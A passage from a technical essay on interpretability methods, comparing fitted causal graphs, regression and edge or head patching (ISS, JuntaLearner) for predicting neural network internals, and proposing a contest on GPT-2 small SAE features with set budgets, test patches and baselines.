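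For the main experiment, Khanzadeh and colleagues built networks with a single internal unit for each digit. The candidate models differed in how these units responded to shape and colour. An intervention could recolour a digit or replace it with one of the other size. Recolouring carried a penalty equal to the change on a scale from green (0) to red (1), and replacement carried a penalty of 1. With a limit of 0.5, ISS needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, with a total penalty of 4.0, compared with 33.9 for random interventions under the same stopping rule. The true model was among the candidates for 96% of images, and for those images every certificate was correct to within 0.05 in the network's output probability.

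The method failed on three networks in which a separate pathway uses the pointer's colour to make the selection, bypassing the pointer's own unit. Patching that unit therefore has no effect. In every candidate, however, the unit controls the selection, so patching it would not help ISS distinguish between candidates. With a limit of 1 and patches to that unit allowed, 97% of runs ended with an invalid certificate and no warning.

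Twenty random interventions refuted 69% of these invalid certificates. If an error affects a share ρ of interventions, detecting it with probability 1 − β takes about log(1/β)/ρ random checks. For an error that affects 5% of interventions, a 95% chance of detection takes about 60 checks, and 20 checks would miss the error about 36% of the time.

Different graphs of a language model could easily share a mistake. If three methods all use the same SAE features, none of their graphs can represent an influence that travels through the SAE's reconstruction error, so the graphs may agree on a wrong prediction. Testing patches on which the graphs' predictions disagree eliminates graphs efficiently but can miss these shared mistakes, so a researcher also needs random patches to find out whether the remaining graphs predict accurately.

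ISS's exact search would not scale to a large network, because its worst-case running time is exponential and it needs each node's possible parents as input. A researcher with only a few fitted graphs to compare could instead compute each graph's predictions for thousands of possible patches, then run the patches for which the predictions differ most.

### A fair contest

No published study appears to compare fitted graphs, ordered regression and edge patching on held-out joint patches. Shah and colleagues come closest. They tested how well a regression and single-filter ablation predicted the network's output under unseen joint ablations, but they fitted no graph and predicted no internal variables. The regression also used more than four times as many runs as ablating every filter once would take. They report that it still did better with half to a fifth as many runs, so extra data probably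 doesn't explain its whole advantage.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) also learn from joint patches. Their method, JuntaLearner, patches sets of attention heads while holding a random selection of later heads at their normal values, and learns which sets do the most damage. The sets start large and shrink during training, which worked better than patching single heads throughout.

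In GPT-2 small, the usual scoring wrongly ranks the backup name-movers above the primary ones (0.74 against 0.14). Holding later heads fixed reverses the order (0.60 for the backups against 1.16 for the primaries). Across five tasks and three models of up to 8 billion parameters, removing the heads that JuntaLearner ranked highest damaged task performance more than removing those chosen by EAP or EAP-ig, and at least as much as removing those chosen by exact single-head patching. The tests used held-out prompts, but JuntaLearner ranks heads and doesn't predict the result of a particular patch.

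A direct contest could work as follows:

- **Nodes:** Every method gets the same 64 SAE features, 16 from each of four layers of GPT-2 small, with the same bins and the computation order, which permits 1,536 arrows.
- **Budget:** Each method gets 17,800 forward passes, the number that the ENCO design would need for 64 features, and a backward pass counts as two. If testing an arrow takes one pass, edge patching could test each permitted arrow on 11 pairs of prompts.
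- **Fitting:** Each method chooses every node's parents, and the researcher then fits the same multi-logit model to the runs that method collected. Edge patching has to save some of its budget for this.
- **Test patches:** On new prompts, the researcher replaces each feature with probability 0.1, using values from independently drawn prompts and keeping the SAE's error. A second test uses probability 0.5, and a third patches groups of features that may back each other up.
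- **Score:** Each model receives the patched values and the levels of the first layer's features, and predicts the level of every other unpatched feature. The score for a run is the share it gets wrong.

Each test needs 3,830 runs to give fixed-sample intervals on all three pairwise differences, with margins of 0.05 and 95% confidence overall. If each feature is patched with probability 0.1, any particular pair would be patched together in only about 38 of those runs, so the third test is necessary.

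The comparison also needs baselines. Most SAE features are off on most prompts, so a model that always predicts "off" could have a low error rate. A model with no arrows would show how much of each score comes from features being mostly off. A model with all 1,536 permitted arrows, fitted with a penalty on the size of its coefficients, would show whether choosing a sparse graph improves the predictions or only makes them easier to read.
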